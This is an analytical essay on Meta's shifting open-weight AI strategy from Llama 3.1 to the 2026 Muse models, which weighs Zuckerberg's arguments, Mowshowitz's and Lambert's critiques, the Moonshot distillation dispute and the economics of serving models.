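Shortly before the weights came out, the White House gave its own explanation for K3's quality. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model, on a large scale (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). He also said Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models.

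Fable came out only about two weeks before K3. In a reply carried by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026), Moonshot employee Randy Xia joked that researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record. Shen, in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026), reported that some researchers saw no evidence for the accusation and pointed to K3's technical innovations.

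Xia's timeline makes it unlikely that Fable shaped most of K3. It doesn't rule out distillation, because a developer can add another model's answers late in training, and older Claude models had been available for much longer. Lambert thought distillation had contributed relatively little at most. Mowshowitz was sure Moonshot had distilled Claude, and noted that K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude, but he thought distillation did not come close to fully explaining K3.

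Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, gives Zuckerberg's argument some support that he didn't use in 2024. A rival can buy access to a closed model and train on its answers without breaking into the company's systems. But the company can limit each customer's use, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Someone who has the weights can generate as many answers as their machines allow. They can also see the probability the model gives to every possible next token, which is more useful for training a smaller model than the finished text.

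### Zuckerberg's case in 2026

By August 2026, Zuckerberg was arguing in Meta's essay that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months and that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He warned that delaying American releases by as little as a month could put American leadership at significant risk.

Two years earlier he had argued that Meta could release a model because competition was so close that doing so wouldn't give away a massive advantage over the next best one. He was then talking about Meta's commercial position. The two remarks are compatible if the model is no better than its rivals, since the country loses little when Meta gives away the third-best model in America. They are much harder to reconcile if the model is the best, as he expected Llama to become. If two months are so valuable, publishing the leading model's weights on the first day gives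 up a great deal, even if spies would have had them by the third month.

His support for export controls on chips creates a related problem. He wrote that the controls had slowed foreign labs and that America should keep them. But Meta used Nvidia H100s, which American rules barred from sale to China, to produce the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, and then let Chinese companies download them. Those companies would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than Meta had needed to train it. A government can reasonably restrict chips and allow open models, since China needs chips for its other AI work, but more effective controls make a free American model more valuable to China.

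Zuckerberg opposed restrictions on foreign open models. He argued that blocking them would leave Americans with worse AI and put more power in fewer hands, and that the country should instead make its own open models the best in the world. To achieve this, he wanted American labs to have fewer restrictions on training data and the freedom to distil other models. He wrote that developers should be able to learn from anything they can observe. By this principle, Moonshot would have done nothing wrong by learning from Claude's answers, whatever Anthropic's terms of service say.

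### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

The Trump administration was meanwhile deciding what to do about Chinese open models. Lambert quotes an Axios report that officials had considered measures including cutting several Chinese labs off from American business and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. He objects that such rules would leave Americans using closed models with strict safeguards while attackers elsewhere used capable Chinese models without those safeguards.

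On 24 July, three days before Moonshot released K3's weights, technology companies published a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The Next Web (2026) counted 25 signatories that day. Willison reported 235 by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) and wrote that Microsoft had organised the effort. Meta signed, and so did Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models.

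The signatories argued that being closed doesn't make a model safe, since intruders can breach it and it can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They said that relying on a few closed models also creates a few points where everything can go wrong, and weakens competition. In favor of open models, they made the same argument about scrutiny as Zuckerberg. They also defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique, and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. Willison found that surprising.

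Anthropic didn't sign, but published its own position on the day K3's weights came out. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than America's, and that people might use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, but wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights. According to the summary in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, he objected to releasing the most capable models because developers can't revoke or update the weights afterwards.

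Both sides had money at stake. Axios pointed out that Nvidia gains from every new model that needs its chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn revenue by selling access to models that nobody else has. Anthropic would also benefit directly from a crackdown on companies that distil Claude. But commercial interest doesn't fully explain the companies' positions, because OpenAI has much the same business as Anthropic and signed the letter.

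The two positions differ more over distillation and the most capable systems than over open models in general. Lambert opposes heavy restrictions on open weights, but he thought it very safe for the best models to stay closed for several months before open ones catch up. He made an exception for the models of the time, and believed that even releasing the weights of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had judged unusually dangerous, would have done relatively minor harm.

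## Who benefits when Meta gives its models away?

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg promised developers control, privacy and running costs about half those of GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubted that many people needed these benefits, and he thought Zuckerberg's explanation of how Meta would benefit was confused.

### Who needed Llama 3.1 405B?

Mowshowitz argued that people who only wanted to send a model text and get an answer had little reason to choose Llama, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were better. He thought the weights were mainly useful to people who needed the version without assistant training, had data they couldn't send to another company, or wanted to own everything their product depended on. Some would use Llama to learn, or on principle. Others wanted to do things that OpenAI and Anthropic forbid, from writing adult fiction to committing crimes. Meta's terms also forbade most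 of this, but he didn't expect them to stop anyone.

One reader replied that these needs were hardly niche. That seems right for privacy at least, since hospitals and banks hold many records they can't freely share.

Another reader suggested that Meta could provide most of the benefits without releasing the weights. It could sell cheap access, let customers fine-tune the model, work with a few research groups, and promise never to delete anyone's fine-tuned version. A third reader objected that nobody could rely on such a promise, because Meta might close the service, replace its chief executive, or receive a legal demand to remove something. The second reader conceded that ownership was worth more than they had thought. Meta's later conduct supports the objection. The company moved on from Llama to a new family of models, but anyone who kept a copy of Llama can still run it.

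Closed services can also charge developers more to keep their data private. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* page lists one of Meta's 2026 models at a much lower price for developers who let Meta train on their inputs and outputs.

### Half the cost of GPT-4o

Mowshowitz quotes Alyssa Vance, who laughed at the cost claim. Vance said it held only for a company with millions of dollars' worth of dedicated hardware, a full-time engineering team, some little-known Meta software, and dozens of people using the model at every hour of the year. The company also couldn't be one of the very largest, which Meta's licence excluded.

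Steady demand matters because of how a server runs a model. To produce one token, it has to read all of Llama's 405 billion weights from memory, but during the same pass it can work out the next token for dozens of other users. Serving one person therefore costs almost as much as serving dozens. Suppose that Meta's figure holds for a fully used server and that the server costs the same when idle. The cost per token, compared with GPT-4o, is then

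0.5 ÷ the share of capacity in use.

Llama costs the same as GPT-4o when the server running it is at half capacity. A company that fills its server for 50 of the week's 168 hours uses about 30% of capacity and pays about 1.7 times as much as it would for GPT-4o, not counting the cost of engineers.

But most users didn't need to run the model themselves. A reader of Mowshowitz's post pointed out that the hosting company Fireworks charged $3 per million tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, whether the model read or wrote them. Anthropic charged $3 for reading and $15 for writing with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a job with a million tokens each way cost $6 with Llama and $18 with Claude. Hosts could meet Vance's conditions by pooling demand from many customers, and they had to compete on price because others could offer the same model. The same reader thought Llama was noticeably slower, and customers who used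 a host gave up some of the privacy Zuckerberg had promised.

### Models for making models

Mowshowitz expected the 405B version to be used mainly for building other models, including evaluating them and writing their training data. For ordinary work, he thought most people would fine-tune smaller models, since the 70B version seemed nearly as good. He concluded that the large model's effective purpose was "to help those behind in AI build AIs". Leading AI companies gained less because they already had strong models.

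Zuckerberg would count this as a success because start-ups and universities are among those lagging behind. Mowshowitz worried that Chinese developers are also among them. He was also uneasy that the most exciting use of a model was to make more models.

He was also unconvinced that openness helps people who don't build anything. When Rowan Cheung asked how AI would affect people's livelihoods, Zuckerberg answered that open source would lift all boats. Mowshowitz wondered why people who lose their jobs to AI would care whether its weights are public. Cheaper models might replace them sooner. These workers could still gain from lower prices and new businesses, but Zuckerberg would have to show that the gains reach them.

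### What was in it for Meta?

Meta earns most of its money from advertising and needs AI to run its products, so in 2024 it treated a language model as something to buy or make cheaply. Zuckerberg had already seen openness lower Meta's costs when other companies adopted its published data-centre designs, which let suppliers make more of the same equipment and charge less for it. He hoped that outside developers would likewise make Llama faster and cheaper to run, and that Meta would never have to depend on a competitor's model.

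But Meta could have had that last benefit without giving the model away, because it comes from building a model. Meta released the weights to get outside improvements and a chance to make Llama the industry standard. A free model also limits what competitors can charge. One reader thought this was a large part of Meta's motive, since it would take money from companies that might one day threaten Meta.

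Chris McKay, who runs a news site about AI, doubted that Meta would profit. In *The Illusion of Open Source AI*, published the day after the release, McKay argued that companies often don't gain from technology they open. Apple opened WebKit, its browser engine, and Google adopted it and went on to win 65% of the browser market. Google opened Android, which helped Samsung and Huawei. But Android is a poor example, because Google makes a great deal of money from searches and app sales on other companies' phones, the kind of indirect return Zuckerberg was hoping for.

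McKay's point about outside improvements is stronger. A programmer who fixes Linux can send back a few changed lines, which the maintainers can read and add to the main version. But someone who fine-tunes Llama ends up with billions of slightly different numbers, and Meta had no established way of merging thousands of such versions into its next model. McKay went too far in calling Llama a donation, since Meta could still use the tools and research methods that outsiders published.

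Giving the models away could also hurt Meta. Mowshowitz expected spammers to use open models against Facebook and Instagram in particular, although he thought the 405B version was too expensive for most of them.

### The quarrel with Apple

Zuckerberg repeated his complaint about Apple to Cheung for more than four minutes. Mowshowitz asked Claude and Llama which features Apple had blocked. Their answers included tracking users across apps, taking payments without giving Apple a share, and running a games platform inside Messenger. He concluded that Meta had been trying to escape Apple's fees, collect data that Apple protects, and take over Apple's customer relationships. He added that people who wanted a more open phone could buy an Android one, as he had.

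Lists that two chatbots produced from memory are weak evidence, and the two lists differed. Even if they were accurate, they would only explain why Apple refused, which Zuckerberg didn't need to dispute. He was complaining that a company whose products run on someone else's platform has to accept the platform owner's decisions.

For that reason, one reader accused Mowshowitz of being disingenuous. The reader thought Zuckerberg plainly meant that he had suffered under a closed system and wanted AI to be more like Android, Linux or at least Windows. The reader also pointed out that Meta keeps the operating system of its Quest headsets closed, so Zuckerberg was hardly a zealot for open source.

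They also disagreed about a supposed contradiction in the letter. Zuckerberg says Meta can give Llama away because others will have similarly strong models, but he also says Meta must build Llama to avoid being trapped in someone else's ecosystem. Mowshowitz asked, "Which is it?" The reader answered that good alternatives existed but were closed, and that if developers built everything around them, Meta might later have no practical choice but to use them too.

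That answer resolves the contradiction, but it also means Meta has a reason to give models away only if nobody else does. By mid-2026 several Chinese companies were releasing models better than any Llama. Developers had an open alternative whatever Meta did, although an American company might not want to depend on a Chinese one.

### From Llama to Muse

Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025 to a poor reception. It had advertised a high ranking on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, but had earned that ranking with an unreleased version tuned for conversation. WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, reports that the two models scored 18 and 13 on the Artificial Analysis index, where the leaders in April 2026 scored 57. Those leaders were a year newer, but Llama 4 was not the most advanced AI of 2025.

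That summer Meta began rebuilding its AI work from scratch, with Alexandr Wang leading its new Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg called for restraint that July, which Nolan read as a sign that Meta might release less.

| Date | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | open weights |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | closed |
| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | closed, with a paid tier for developers |
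| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | open weights |
| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | closed |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | open weights, with limits on hosting |

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page lists no Llama model after Llama 4, although some websites have reported a Llama 5. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presents the April model, which scored 52 on the index, as the first of a new family. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the model as a turn away from the open Llama strategy.

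Meta then began charging for its models, which it had said it didn't need to do. *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the company introduced the paid tier while looking for ways to earn money from AI. Zuckerberg had once said he would open models when the model was not the product. In October 2026, he and Wang gave an interview to the podcast Cheeky Pint, which titled one segment of the episode, *Muse Wonder* (2026), "Why the model is the product". Zuckerberg also recalled committing $100 billion or more before he had seen the new models. With that much at stake, giving away the best one would be an expensive way for Meta to save on inputs.

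### "The Future is for Everyone"

Zuckerberg published his second essay on 10 August 2026. On the same day Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from its larger ones. Hugging Face (2026) recommended the model for running privately on one's own machine. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence with few conditions.

In the essay, Zuckerberg argues that individuals should direct superintelligence and use it mainly to invent things, and that society stays safe when no one person, company or AI holds too much of it. He expects everyone to have a personal agent that looks after their health, work and finances. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and auction extra computing power.

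In 2024 Zuckerberg wanted to spread power by letting people download Llama, but in 2026 he mostly wants to do so by giving them access to an agent that Meta runs, with a private mode that even Meta can't look into. He still calls open source an important force, but he promises only that Meta will "resume releasing some open source models soon", which he says it can do now that its new lab is up and running.

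The essay also answers Mowshowitz's 2024 question about how Meta would make money after giving its model away. Mowshowitz guessed that it would exploit people's data and social connections. Zuckerberg instead describes selling computing power and running the agents himself, though Meta still offers developers a discount in exchange for their data.

Zuckerberg wrote that no one, including him, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. Under his plan, Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and check each model against them. This is more than he offered in 2024, but he didn't say what the criteria would be. He also controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who disagree with him.

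Analysts offered commercial explanations. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* attributes the return to open models to the rising cost of running AI and companies' wish for control. In *Meta open-sources its strongest AI model*, a Wallstreetcn article, Bao (2026) wrote that Zuckerberg wanted to justify capital spending of up to $145 billion that year. Bao also quoted Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, who thought Meta could fill a gap because most of its American rivals sold closed models.

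### Muse Spark Open

On the day of the essay, Zuckerberg also said that Meta would open Muse Spark 1.2, then its newest model. Meta opened it in October, after releasing two stronger models. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta wouldn't say whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, of which each token uses only 42 billion. That is about a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B uses, and it weakens part of Vance's objection. Meta ran the model on two Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them, which is enough if each weight takes up one byte. At the 1.2 terabytes per second that Meta gives for one of these machines, reading the weights for one token takes

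42 gigabytes ÷ 1,200 gigabytes per second ≈ 0.035 seconds,

or about 29 tokens per second at best. Llama 3.1 405B would manage about three. A single user can therefore run a strong model at a useful speed, although a busy host will still produce each token more cheaply.

The licence for Muse Spark Open may let Meta earn money from companies that host the model. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that developers can adapt the model or build it into their software for free, but companies that sell it as a hosted service need a separate agreement once they pass $20 million in revenue over 12 months. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) gives the limit as $20 million a month. Under either limit, large hosts may have to pay Meta and could pass the cost on, which would reduce the savings that made Llama attractive.

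Lambert was also unsure whether developers could safely use the model to generate training data, because the licence terms extend to its outputs. Mowshowitz had expected this use to matter most in 2024. Lambert thought many people would ignore the terms and that Meta would pursue only flagrant violations.

Mowshowitz judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by a wide margin, but behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. In Meta's own tests, it scored 61.8 on an agent benchmark, compared with 31.1 for the American model Inkling. On a coding benchmark, it scored 76.4, compared with 85 for Kimi K3.

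### Why Meta kept Muse Wonder closed

Three days earlier, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) had introduced the company's most capable models, available to developers through its paid services. Lambert ranked them behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and about level with OpenAI's and Google's best. In *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, Constantin (2026) quoted Wang as saying that Meta will "generally not open-source our most powerful models", for reasons of both safety and capabilities.

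Constantin contrasted this with a podcast Zuckerberg had recorded about five weeks before, in which he called it quite dangerous for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. His essay makes a similar charge against labs that keep powerful models for themselves. Meta was not strictly keeping Muse Wonder for itself, since anyone could pay to use it. But by that standard OpenAI and Anthropic were also sharing the models they sold, and Zuckerberg's 2024 letter had presented such closed services as the problem.

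Constantin also pointed out that European law rewards Meta's division between open and closed models, because it exempts free and open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risks. Muse Glimmer is more likely to qualify than Muse Spark Open, whose commercial limits make its eligibility doubtful.

Meta has both safety and commercial reasons to keep its strongest model closed, so we can't tell from that choice alone which mattered more. The delay in opening Muse Spark 1.2 is slightly more informative. Stronger Chinese models were already available for download by late August, so releasing it then would probably have added little risk. Meta spent some of the time on extra safety training, which is a good reason to wait. But it also had a new paid service to establish, and by the time it opened the model, it had a better product to sell.

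### The forecasts

Zuckerberg wrongly predicted that Llama would become the most advanced model from 2025. Meta came close to the front in October 2026, but with a closed model under another name. He also expected most developers to start using mainly open models once Llama 3.1 came out. Lambert describes fast-growing demand for open models and many companies that want to own their AI, which suggests a shift in that direction but doesn't show that most developers have switched. In October 2026 Wang still predicted that most of the world's AI would run on open models. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang also expected Chinese developers to use Meta's model and welcomed this.

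Mowshowitz correctly doubted that Llama would become the standard. He also saw "every reason to think" that Meta would keep releasing its models "until stopped", but Meta closed its best ones without anyone forcing it to. His kinder explanation in 2024, that Zuckerberg was talking like a salesman and might later hold something back, was closer to what happened.

Wang's rule resembles the limit Mowshowitz wanted on how capable open models may be at a given time. But the rule depends on how good Meta's best model is, so the models Meta is willing to open can become more capable with each generation. An absolute limit has to come from Meta's safety thresholds. Meta said Muse Spark Open had met them, but it released the weights before publishing the full evaluation.
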